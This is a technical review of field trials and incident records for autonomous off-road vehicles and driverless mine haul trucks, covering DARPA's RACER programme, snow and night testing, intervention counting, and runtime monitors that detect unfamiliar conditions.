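DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) in 2021 and ran eight off-road experiments before closing it in early 2026. Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington each wrote software for identical vehicles, based on a Polaris buggy and fitted with lidars, cameras and radar. Differences in the teams' results should therefore come mainly from the software.

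The first RACER experiment was in spring 2022 on six desert courses at Fort Irwin, California. According to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), the teams completed more than 40 runs of about 3 km, with top speeds just under 9 m/s. The second was on steeper, more slippery ground at Camp Roberts. For the third, back at Fort Irwin in March 2023, Army Technology reports more than 55 runs of about 6–18 km with nobody aboard and a safety operator in a chase vehicle. Top speed rose to 11 m/s, but the fleet covered 396 km in 24.6 hours, an average of 4.5 m/s. Neither account reports how often a person intervened.

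DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) states that the software works without GPS or prior maps, and that vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests. It gives no distances or intervention rates, so readers can't tell whether all the runs were completed without intervention or only the best ones.

Two papers on RACER vehicles give more detail, and both relied on GPS to some extent. Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues (2025), in *Long Range Navigator (LRN)*, assumed that the vehicle knew its GPS position. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, drove between GPS waypoints and deliberately made the GPS less accurate, which tests poor positioning but not a complete outage.

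DARPA also reports that retraining a model for new terrain, which used to take weeks, now takes a day. *Few-shot Semantic Learning for Robust Multi-Biome 3D Semantic Mapping in Off-Road Environments* (Atha, Lei et al., 2024) describes how JPL's team did it. They started with an existing image network, trained on a large general collection, and adjusted it using 496 images of desert, grassland and scrub. People labelled only about a quarter of the pixels, concentrating on rocks and other rare hazards. On two public datasets from places the network had not seen, adding 50 newly labelled images raised its score (mIoU) from 52.9% to 66.6% on one and from 55.5% to 67.2% on the other.

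The team's own images came from daytime driving without snow, so these results don't show how quickly the team could adapt the network to a snowfield or to night. For retraining, the team picks some new images from moments when a person intervened or the vehicle reversed. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but a second run over the same course then tests the network on a place it has trained on. Each retraining also produces a new network, which complicates a safety case built on results from an earlier one.

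### Counting interventions

Schmittle and colleagues ran their trial on a 12-ton tracked vehicle, which had to reach a point 660 m away across three hills, two of them densely wooded. Its ordinary planner had a sensing range of 50 m and otherwise headed straight for the goal. The team added a network to find distant openings in camera images and trained it on 1,901 hand-labelled images from another vehicle of the same type.

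Without the network, the vehicle got stuck among trees near a ditch, and a person had to drive it 60 m. With the network, it needed no help, but it drove 1,435 m instead of 942 m and took 42 seconds longer. There was time for only one run with the network and one without, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Interventions per completed journey would be a fairer measure than interventions per kilometre, which favours a planner that takes detours because it drives farther to make the same journey.

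In *SALON*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024) tested a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a figure-of-eight course with trails, grass and trees, completing five laps with each of six set-ups. A safety driver intervened to prevent damage.

| Basis for judging the ground | Interventions in five laps | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ground | 23 | 4.7 |
| Surface types from an image network | 22 | 3.6 |
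| Roughness, learned beforehand | 19 | 4.0 |
| Human driving, learned beforehand | 4 | 4.8 |
| SALON, low roughness limit | 3 | 3.6 |
| SALON, higher roughness limit | 4 | 4.4 |

SALON learns during the drive to link the ground's appearance to the roughness measured on the vehicle. It then sets a speed limit to keep the predicted roughness below a chosen level. It can't safely learn about trees this way, so a person marks a tree in advance.

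At the low limit, SALON needed 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 interventions over five laps. The software was probably improving, so the laps were not repeats of the same test. The first lap matters most for a vehicle arriving at a new site. On that lap, SALON needed two interventions at each limit, while the system that had learned from human driving needed one.

Teams also count interventions differently. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), the safety driver drove past the trouble spot so that it would not count twice. In the trials for *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), operators could intervene only by taking full control, which ended the run. Schmittle and colleagues did not count failures to perceive a nearby obstacle, because they were studying long-range guidance. If a vehicle headed for the same unseen rock three times, the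 count could therefore be three, one or zero. A published count is hard to use without the counting rule and a reason for each intervention.

### Slowing down when predictions are uncertain

Gibson and colleagues trained a model to predict both where the vehicle will go over the next five seconds and how far off that prediction might be. The uncertainty grows at each step:

Pₜ₊₁ = A Pₜ Aᵀ + Q Δt

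The covariance matrix P describes the uncertainty in position, heading and forward speed. A describes how existing errors carry forward; for example, a heading error becomes a sideways error. Q is the new uncertainty, which a neural network predicts from the vehicle's motion and commands, and Δt is 0.02 seconds. If Q added 0.1 m² of sideways variance per second and nothing else contributed, the variance after five seconds would be 0.5 m², a standard deviation of about 0.7 m.

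The planner penalises paths on which this spread of positions touches an obstacle. The vehicle slows down between two trees because the spread fits through the gap only at low speed. In an open field, the same uncertainty adds no penalty, so the vehicle can drive fast.

The longest reported run covered 3.3 km through fields, trees and trails at an average of 6.2 m/s. At a creek, lidar reflections from the water produced a false deep ditch in the map, and the vehicle stopped and reversed. The team then ended the run because of an unrelated safety problem in the chase vehicle. At another site, the new planner drove the vehicle slowly through a gap between a tree and a ditch about 1.2 m deep. The vehicle had rolled over into that ditch under an earlier version of the planner with hand-written speed limits.

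These results are encouraging for driving in tight spaces, but the model does not necessarily slow the vehicle on unfamiliar ground. Gibson and colleagues explain that its uncertainty estimate mainly reflects scatter in the training data rather than gaps in it. The model also receives no information about surface type. In one muddy field, the vehicle kept a high throttle and slid sideways at about 5 m/s, avoiding a collision partly because there was plenty of room. The team's desert, ranch and coastal data presumably included no ice, so the predicted uncertainty on ice might be far too small.

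The model accounts for errors in the vehicle's motion but not in its map. The planner treats unseen ground as impassable and plans far enough ahead to stop before reaching it. This does not protect the vehicle from a ditch that the map shows as level ground. Gibson and colleagues report that hitting ditches too fast was the main cause of serious vehicle damage in the project. They chose their examples from places where perception was working well, to show what the planner could do.

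### Underground and in the dark

Robots underground get no satellite signal, and dust, smoke and darkness can disable several of their sensors at once. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams sent robots into mines, an unfinished nuclear power station and cave-like passages to find objects. Team CoSTAR, led by JPL, designed its robots assuming that any single sensor might fail. The robots ran several position estimates in parallel, checked each for gaps and sudden jumps, and switched to another when one failed. DARPA awarded points for objects found, so the scores don't measure how often people had to intervene.

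Those checks suit a sensor that stops working, but they would probably help less with the tunnel dust described earlier, which looked like a wall at a constant distance and so produced no gap or jump. *ROAMER* (2024) describes another backup from JPL, in which radar directly measures an all-terrain vehicle's forward speed and helps estimate its position when lidar data drop out.

*M2P2*, by Datar, Pokhrel and colleagues, describes a small wheeled robot that steered using only a thermal camera and a network trained to imitate a human driver. The robot covered 3.6 km, mostly in total darkness, with 11 interventions, or about one every 330 m. Most happened because the network confused pavement with gravel. Although the M2P2 dataset includes forest and off-trail ground, this drive followed a paved trail, so it tested the network in darkness but not on rough terrain.

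The thermal camera also sometimes pauses for 0.4 seconds to recalibrate. This matters little at the robot's walking pace, but a truck moving at 10 m/s would travel 4 m without a new image.

Schmittle and colleagues also tested their long-range network, trained only on daytime videos, at night on a four-legged robot. The robot completed all five runs to a goal 57 m away without help. But street lamps lit part of the course, and five runs are weak evidence, since a robot that needs help in one run out of five would still complete five in a row without help about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

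In *MAMMOTH*, Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026) trained a single network to drive with sensors missing. It takes colour and thermal images, lidar and the robot's speed, and proposes several short paths with a predicted roughness for each. During training, the team randomly hid one or more of these inputs so that the network could not depend on any one of them. They then drove a small robot at about 0.8 m/s through cluttered forest by day and night, switching off one sensor at a time and driving for 12 minutes per condition.

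| Inputs available | Collisions per minute, day | Collisions per minute, night |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| No colour camera | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| No thermal camera | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No lidar | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| No speed reading | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Colour camera only | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Losing one sensor did limited harm, and the robot drove about as well at night as by day. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. For instance, without the thermal camera, the night rate fell from 0.8 to 0.5 collisions per minute, or from about 10 collisions to about 6 in 12 minutes.

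Even with every sensor working, the robot hit something about every 70 m by day. That collision rate is survivable for a slow, light robot but not for a haul truck. The robot reached its goal in 33% of daytime attempts, compared with 17–20% for an established camera-only method. Kotian and colleagues report no success rates for night or for missing sensors.

A switched-off sensor is also easier to handle than one that gives wrong data. During training, hidden inputs disappeared completely, but a lidar in dust keeps sending points, many of them false. These trials don't show whether the network would learn to disregard them. Testers could repeat the experiment with a dusty or half-frosted sensor.

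### Repeating a route under new snow

The main snow trials used a method called teach and repeat. A person drives a route once while the software builds a map, and the vehicle then follows the route by matching new scans to the map. Learned controllers that rely on a stored map could face the same problem as the two trials below, though neither trial used a learned controller.

In *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests*, Baril, Deschênes and colleagues (2022) drove a 590 kg tracked robot for 18.8 km in the forest where the FoMo recordings were later made. Using lidar, the robot made 14 runs over a few days, by day and night, in rain, snow and dry weather. It needed four interventions, three because it lost its position and one because the battery failed. They report one intervention per 4.7 km and say this excludes the battery failure, but that figure counts all four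 interventions. Without the battery failure, the rate would be one per 6.3 km.

The robot lost its position three times in 6.8 km on the day it snowed, once hitting a tree, and not at all in the other 12 km. Averages over the whole trial hide this effect of the weather. Baril and colleagues conclude that the cause was snow building up on the ground, not falling snow. A test on a clear morning after a storm might therefore find a problem that a test during a light flurry would miss.

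For *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025) returned to the forest in March 2025 and had a robot repeat a 570 m route using maps that were 4, 44 and 113 days old. With radar and the newest map, the robot drove the whole route by itself. With the 44-day-old map from January, it drove 91.8% by itself and never lost track of its position, but a person had to help where snowdrifts had made the old path too difficult.

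The reported autonomy rate with the November map, made before the snow, was 84.1%. This overstates the robot's performance, because the team abandoned the run at a sharp turn, and the robot had driven only 218 m of the 577 m route by itself. It had made the map on wheels, turning on the spot, which it could not do on tracks in deep snow. Once it left the old path, its radar view no longer matched the map.

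A flat battery corrupted the lidar logs, so there are no comparable lidar figures. The team reports that lidar generally coped better than radar, but failed when using the November map in places where snowbanks stood up to 3 m high. Both sensors matched the new snow to features that were not there. Deleting every lidar point less than 1.5 m above the sensor solved the problem, because enough trees remained to match. The same fix would probably fail in tundra or on an open haul road, where there is little above that height.

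The robot's own estimate of its error was also unreliable. On the January route, the typical distance from the taught path was 0.15 m according to the radar software but 0.77 m according to satellite measurements. Part of the gap may come from a shift in the satellite measurements between visits, but testers still need an independent measurement of the error.

In both trials, a snowmobile packed the trails beforehand, so the results are better evidence about locating a vehicle in snow than about driving one through it. Both trials also had equipment trouble. Rana and colleagues similarly found that reliability in the field depends on heat, computing delays and ease of repair as well as on algorithms. It makes sense to count battery failures as failures, since losing power in a storm would strand a truck.

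### Weather, sites and sample size

The trials differ too much for their intervention counts to form a ranking, but a table shows where evidence is missing.

| Trial | Vehicle and ground | Distance | Interventions | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, third experiment | Buggies, desert | 396 km | Not given | Varied by team |
| Uncertainty-based planning | Full-size vehicle, fields and trees | 3.3 km | None reported | Surface labels, vehicle model |
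| Long-range guidance | 12-ton tracked vehicle, wooded hills | 1.4 km | 0 | Choice of direction |
| SALON | All-terrain vehicle, trail and grass | Five laps per setting | 3 or 4 | Ground costs, speed limits |
| M2P2 | Small robot, paved trail in the dark | 3.6 km | 11 | Camera to steering and speed |
| MAMMOTH | Small robot, forest by day and night | About 1.9 km in each | 0.7–0.8 collisions per minute | Sensors to path |
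| Subarctic forest | 590 kg robot, packed snow | 18.8 km | 4 | None |
| Snow, January map | Same type of robot, packed snow | 570 m route | At least 1 | None |

Most of the conditions missing from these trials are ones that a team can't arrange. A team can test in darkness on any night and can unplug a sensor at any time, but a snowstorm may come on only one day of a campaign, as it did for Baril and colleagues. The coldest temperature reported for the snow trials was −26 °C. None of these trials reports separate results for driving in dust, although a team could produce it by driving a second truck ahead on a dry road.

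The choice of site can determine the result of a field trial. Schmittle and colleagues picked courses for their four-legged robot to show situations in which the simpler planner would fail. This is reasonable for demonstrating a new method, but the results are weak evidence of how often such situations occur. RACER avoided much of this problem by using shared courses and identical vehicles, so the lack of intervention counts is especially regrettable. A mine could ask someone other than the developer to choose the route and keep it secret until the day of the test.

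Short trials also make good results look more certain than they are. If a vehicle needs help at random, once every 5 km on average, it has a 52% chance of completing a 3.3 km run without help (exp(−3.3/5) = 0.52). One such run is therefore not enough to distinguish this vehicle from one that needs help every 500 km.

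## Incident records from autonomous haul trucks and other working vehicles

Driverless haul trucks have worked in mines commercially since 2008 and have driven much farther than the vehicles in any field trial. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review funded by the US government, cites a count of 1,070 such trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia.

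These incident records are only indirect evidence about learned controllers, because many of the trucks follow surveyed routes by satellite positioning, under largely rule-based control. Mining Monthly reports that about 80% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia are autonomous and follow pre-defined GPS courses. People still make many of the judgements. For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe et al. (2023) interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine, whose tasks included building the virtual model of the mine and clearing objects that the trucks had detected. Clearing these objects is normal work at a mine, though a field trial might well count each clearance as an intervention.

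The record shows what happens to a heavy driverless truck when the road turns slippery, the radio link fails or the map is wrong. A learned controller could face all of these problems too, but the record can't show whether a neural network would recognise thawed mud.

### Counting 998 incidents at one mine

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (*World Safety Journal*, 2022), compared manual and driverless trucks at a mine that changed from one to the other between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar, in Western Australia.

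| | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Most common types | Driver injury (136), contact with another machine (135) | Lane breach (190), proximity detection (135) |
| Leading hazard | Driver awareness (140) | Wet or slippery road (116) |

The driverless rate is about a tenth lower than the manual rate. The rates imply roughly 585,000 manual hours and 499,000 driverless hours. If incidents were independent, the difference of 102 would have a standard error of about 58, so it could be due to chance. What the mine counted as an incident matters much more than this statistical uncertainty.

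Many of the driver injuries were to the back, shoulder or neck, from causes such as heavy loading and rough roads. These injuries can't happen in a truck with nobody in it. A lane breach occurs when a driverless truck drifts out of its assigned path. The list for manual trucks has no such category, perhaps because nobody files a report when a driver drifts and corrects. A proximity detection means the system detected a possible collision with another machine, so many of these were probably near misses that nobody would have recorded with a manual truck.

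Recalculating the rates under different counting rules changes which fleet looks safer:

| Incidents counted | Manual, per million hours | Driverless, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 968 | 866 |
| All except injuries to drivers and technicians | 735 | 860 |
| As above, but also without lane breaches and proximity detections | 735 | 208 |

The last row is too kind to the driverless trucks, because some of the lane breaches were real slides by very heavy vehicles.

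Hours are also a crude measure of exposure, because an hour on a busy wet ramp is more dangerous than an hour on a quiet dry road. The driverless fleet grew as the manual fleet shrank, so the two did much of their driving in different years, with different traffic around them.

The paper's incident rates are also inconsistent. Its combined rate for the whole period is 921 incidents per million hours, but its yearly rates range from 51 to 858, and an average can't be higher than the highest value in it. The reported 91% fall in the incident rate is based on those yearly figures, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

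Pascoe and colleagues nearly missed a significant share of the driverless incidents because the mine had filed them under "financial" impact instead of safety. Anyone compiling an incident record for a learned controller should search repair and production reports as well as safety reports.

Definitions almost certainly vary even more between companies. Rio Tinto gave Haight and Burgess-Limerick figures of 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. At Jimblebar, proximity detections alone come to about 271 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's autonomous rate. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so they may differ from the manual sites in other ways. BHP reports 75% fewer collision incidents with autonomous trucks than at its non-autonomous mines.

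The hazards are more useful to a tester than the incident rates. Wet or slippery roads accounted for 27% of driverless incidents, while rough, wet or slippery roads accounted for 6% of manual ones. Drivers could see the rain, slow down and warn each other, but the driverless trucks could not detect a wet road, so they relied on traction control and on people to set lower speed limits.

The trucks also braked hard for reasons unrelated to the weather, such as a lost radio link or an object on the road. In the early stages, a truck entering a 20 km/h zone would brake abruptly from 60 km/h. Hard braking that might only delay a truck on a dry road could send it out of its lane on a wet one. Tests should combine a slippery road with each event that makes the controller brake hard.

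### Rain, watered roads and the Jimblebar collision

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless trucks in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021. That is about an eighth of the number recorded at Jimblebar alone, so the database holds only a small selection of incidents. Ten of the 53 were losses of traction on roads wet from rain or from recent watering, which mines do to keep dust down.

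In February 2016, a truck slid on a freshly watered road, left its lane, steered back and stayed in it for about 45 m. It then left the lane again, and a safety stop made it brake heavily. It slid about 20 m farther and came to rest about 4 m outside the lane. Stopping is the usual fallback when something goes wrong, but heavy braking did not keep this truck in its lane.

The slope makes this worse. With the wheels braking as hard as the surface allows, the stopping distance is:

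d = v² / [2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)]

In July 2017, a truck lost traction at 47 km/h on an overwatered 7° ramp. According to the incident summary, it "operated as designed". At that speed and slope, a truck needs about 23 m to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.5 and 113 m if it is 0.2. If the coefficient is below about 0.12, the truck can't stop at all. The controller has to respond safely before the truck reaches the ramp, so a test that starts with the truck already on it may leave the controller no correct action.

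The best-known case is the collision at Jimblebar on 16 March 2019. According to the regulator's statement, quoted in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an unloaded truck lost traction as a storm passed and slid into the path of a loaded one. At impact, the unloaded truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The rain came so suddenly that BHP had not lowered the speed limit. The regulator issued an improvement notice, and Mining Technology pointed out that the state's code of practice had no specific guidance on heavy rain.

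A test on a road that is already wet would miss this problem, because somebody has usually set the lower speed limit by then. The road should become wet during the run, from rain or a water cart, and testers should time how long the controller or its supervisors take to slow the truck. They should also run the test at night, because a camera that recognises wet ground by day might not recognise it in the dark. Mining Monthly's *BHP issued with improvement notice over Jimblebar crash* puts the collision at about 11 pm.

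### An intersection that existed only in the control system

*Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a report by the regulator WorkSafe WA, describes an earlier collision during a night shift. A control room operator told a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart had a screen showing the truck's assigned path but was not fully aware of the turn, and tried to avoid the truck too late. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The water cart driver had minor injuries.

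Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the collision happened at Jimblebar in August 2014. Pascoe and colleagues write that the industry in Western Australia introduced prediction software only after this collision. The software predicts where other vehicles are heading, which lets a truck slow down earlier.

Testers who scored the truck on how closely it followed its assigned path would have rated this turn as correct. In a better test, a person drives towards the truck, and testers assign the truck a turn that the person has no reason to expect. They would need a dummy vehicle or a remotely driven one for the final approach. They should also test the reverse case, in which the ground has changed but the map has not.

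Vehicle conflicts like this were the most common type in the database, with 18 incidents, seven of them collisions. In one, a water cart driver saw the truck on the screen and judged there was enough room, but the truck's wheels locked when it braked. In another, at night, a light tower shone into the driver's windscreen and the water cart stopped 3 m from the truck. Darkness can therefore cause an incident by affecting the people around a truck, even when the truck's lidar works perfectly.

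People may also come to trust the trucks too much. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect this happened when a light vehicle crossed an intersection without stopping, less than 10 m from a turning truck. They note that the same behaviour combined with a loss of traction could plausibly kill someone.

### Trucks that moved while people were boarding

In December 2019, a trailer that provided radio coverage failed at another Western Australian mine site, and two driverless trucks stopped. DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, describes the incident in *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021).

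Two autonomous trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their radio link, and the system keeps a safety zone around any vehicle it can't contact. The trucks still had a link, but staff believed they had lost it and could not move, so they sent two operators to drive them away. Staff then deactivated the nearby vehicles in the control system. When they deactivated the last one, its safety zone disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and resumed their previous commands. One operator got into the first truck's cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

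The trucks had status lights, but the operators did not notice them, and the trucks did not detect that someone was about to climb aboard. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that every system worked as designed and the result was still dangerous, so they recommend analysing interactions as well as component failures.

A collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine earlier in 2019 also followed a radio failure. According to one press account quoted in *Not so autonomous*, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected a truck parked behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The paper reports that Fortescue denied any failure of its autonomous system.

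Many test plans would record both events as passes as soon as the trucks stopped. The test should continue until the vehicle is driving normally again. Testers could restore the radio link, clear the fault and deactivate nearby vehicles in different orders, with a dummy at the ladder and an obstacle behind the truck. They would also need to check what a learned controller does with a map and position estimate from before the stop.

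### A winter in British Columbia

The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for 24–30 November describes an empty driverless truck that slid out of its lane "during snowy conditions". Nine of these summaries from the winter of 2025–26 contain 21 entries that mention sliding, spinning or lost traction by driverless haul trucks, and 20 that mention the same for other haul trucks.

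| Week | Driverless trucks | Other haul trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 24–30 November | 2 | 1 |
| 8–14 December | 2 | 6 |
| 15–21 December | 2 | 2 |
| 22–28 December | 5 | 2 |
| 29 December–4 January | 3 | 5 |
| 26 January–1 February | 1 | 0 |
| 9–15 February | 0 | 2 |
| 16–22 February | 1 | 1 |
| 23 February–1 March | 5 | 1 |

The summaries don't give how many hours the trucks operated, so the similar totals don't show that the risks are similar. Drivers have trouble on these roads too. One truck not described as autonomous was travelling at 33 km/h when it began to slide, and it slid about 400 m.

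Of the 21 driverless slides, 12 ended in the oncoming lane. In the week before Christmas, one truck travelling at 33 km/h slid about 94 m. Its average deceleration (v²/2d) was 0.45 m/s², less than a twentieth of g. Another truck was travelling at only 16 km/h when it slid into the oncoming lane. Tests on snow should include low speeds and measure where the truck ends up as well as whether it stops.

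Some slides followed an earlier incident. In January 2024, according to the Government of British Columbia (2024), a loaded driverless truck stopped on a ramp because another had strayed into the oncoming lane. When the loaded truck tried to climb again, its wheels spun and it slid backwards into the truck behind. In November 2025, a driverless truck slid while leaving the workshop, and after a person took control, it slid backwards more than 80 m. A hill start with a full load on snow belongs in the test set, and handing control to a person is not a reliable fallback on ice. Driverless trucks can also collide with each other. In January 2026, the Government of British Columbia reported that an empty driverless truck had slid down a ramp, spun round and damaged another driverless truck.

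### Little record of dust, cold or lost positioning

None of the nine summaries attributes a driverless-truck incident to dust, extreme cold or a lost or false satellite position. Pascoe and colleagues' list of driverless hazards has no category for these conditions either. This is weak evidence that they are harmless, because most entries are one sentence long and the weather is mentioned for only one of the 21 slides involving driverless trucks. A truck that stops because dust looks like a wall may cause only a production delay, which the mine has no duty to report. The mine may also have filed a false obstacle under "road obstacle" or a frozen sensor under "technology breakdown".

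Reports of incidents outside winter contain no more information about sensors. In June 2026, the Government of British Columbia (2026) reported that a loaded driverless truck had stopped about 3 m from a light vehicle that entered its path. The government's *Incidents Reported July 20th to 26th, 2026* (2026) includes a driverless truck that hit a rock while climbing at about 12 km/h. According to *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, a union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile said in August 2025 that one driverless truck had overturned and another had hit a shovel. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March.

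To find sensor-related incidents, a mine would have to keep the sensor logs from every unexplained stop and record the dust level, temperature and satellite positioning quality at the time. These records matter even more for a learned controller, because its mistakes may leave no broken part.

### What companies claim in 2026

Gonzalez (2026) writes in *Autonomous mining's next challenge* that the industry must now prove autonomy can operate at commercial scale. Autonomous fleets have grown. Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026) reports that Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck. In *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026), EACON, a supplier founded in China, claims more than 2,500 automated trucks and 120 million km. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half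 a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes at Australia's Roy Hill mine.

An incident rate is the number of incidents per hour or kilometre driven, and tonnes hauled cannot replace either measure. Neither the Komatsu nor the EACON announcement gives a number of incidents. The word "safely" also needs a definition. In a 2019 statement about a collision between two of the company's driverless trucks, Fortescue's chief executive said the fleet had "safely travelled" 24.7 million km.

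Companies have also described fleets working at −40 °C in Inner Mongolia and at high altitude in Tibet, driverless trucks on unpaved oilfield roads, and trucks with end-to-end learning tested in Michigan snow. The Michigan trucks are the most relevant to learned controllers. Any of these claims would count as safety evidence only if the company published the hours driven in the stated condition, the incidents in those hours and its rule for counting them.

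EACON's Australian announcement is more specific about operating conditions than most. Six converted trucks run without safety drivers at a gold mine near Kalgoorlie, but only on the day shift, while the site team prepares for night work. This is a sensible way to start, but the trucks' daytime hours will provide little evidence of how they drive in the dark.

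## Monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions, and what the vehicle does next

A mine can forbid night work until it has evidence from night driving, but other untested conditions, such as thick dust, ice or a jammed satellite signal, can occur in the middle of a shift. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the vehicle drives and can restrict or override the controller. When the monitor detects a problem, the vehicle responds with a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or switching to a simpler controller.

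### Forbidden, unfamiliar or wrong

Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors that check whether conditions are permitted, monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that detect inputs the network gets wrong. For example, a truck's network might be trained on daytime data even though the truck is also permitted to operate at night. At dusk, the first kind of monitor raises no alarm, the second should raise one, and the third should raise one only if the network starts to misidentify the road.

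Researchers have mostly scored monitors on how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that good scores can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the monitor that catches the most errors. Networks can also fail on familiar inputs, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that they often misclassify some of their own training data.

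Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. Its network may become very uncertain under a black ceiling, although the colour doesn't matter for avoiding collisions.

### Distance from the training data

Some detectors measure how far a new input lies from the training data. An image network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it assigns a label. After training, engineers run the training images through the network and compute the mean and covariance of the features for each class. While the vehicle drives, the monitor uses these to compute the squared distance from a new image's features to the nearest class, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. Park and colleagues used the same distance formula to label ground in the STONE dataset.

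Suppose a monitor uses two independent features. In training images of gravel, one averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the other averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A dusty image gives 14 and 8, so D² = (4/2)² + (3/1)² = 13. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of gravel images have a D² below 6.0. With 6.0 as its limit, the monitor flags the dusty image, but it also flags 5% of ordinary gravel images.

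In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that training a network to tell certain classes apart need not teach it what distinguishes them from something new. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance detector had an AUROC of 0.537, which means it had a 53.7% chance of scoring a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

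Selecting better features helps only if engineers know which unfamiliar conditions to detect. In larger networks, keeping just the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features selected for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets, so a detector tuned on dust might get worse at recognising snow.

### Disagreement and predicted error

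Another family of monitors uses several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where training data are plentiful and to differ where data are missing. If three networks predict that a truck will slide sideways by 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 m, the standard deviation is 0.05 m. If they predict 0.1, 0.9 and 1.7 m, it is 0.8 m, and the monitor should flag the conditions as unfamiliar.

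Predictions can also be uncertain because the ground itself varies, which more training would not cure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate this from missing knowledge. Each network predicts a spread of outcomes with entropy H (a measure of how wide the spread is), and the monitor computes:

u = H(all predictions pooled) − average of H(each prediction)

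The value of u is zero when every network predicts the same wide spread, and large when each predicts a narrow spread in a different place. Seo and colleagues set the alarm limit using familiar recordings kept out of training. They tested the method in simulation and on a robot arm, but not on a vehicle.

Running an ensemble of several networks takes time, and Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical monitoring during operation. They add that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time.

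A single network can instead predict the size of its own error. For a prediction ŷ and true value y, training minimises:

L = ½[(y − ŷ)² · e^(−ℓ) + ℓ]

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the predicted variance. A larger ℓ reduces the penalty for a big error but adds a separate penalty, so L is lowest when the predicted variance matches the typical squared error. The network can learn to predict this variance only from errors in its training data, and only if its inputs show when errors are likely. The motion model that Gibson and colleagues used had no visual inputs, so it did not predict the slides in mud.

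### Limits checked without the network

A physical check compares a measurement with a limit that engineers derived from the vehicle, whether or not the input is familiar. It could compare wheel speed with ground speed measured by radar, satellite position with odometry, or the steering delay with its normal value. With a slip limit of 30%, the check would trigger if the wheels turned at 10 m/s while the truck moved at 6.5 m/s. Such checks can reveal thawed mud and cold hydraulics, which an image-only detector would probably miss.

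Dario and colleagues explain that these checks work well when engineers can measure the vehicle's state and define the hazard. Vision often has no straightforward alternative to a network, so no simple rule can check whether a dark shape is a rock or a shadow. A slip check also responds only once the wheels are in the mud.

### A false alarm every two seconds

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar frames and the camera delivers 10 frames a second, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, or 18,000 times in a ten-hour shift. To get only one false alarm per shift, developers would have to reduce the rate to 1 in 360,000 frames.

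Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when it catches nearly every unfamiliar frame. If 1% of 10,000 frames are unfamiliar, a detector that flags 95% of those and 5% of the familiar frames produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make a system too slow and cause operators to distrust it. They recommend specifying both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and say that keeping missed detections low matters more for safety than a high AUROC.

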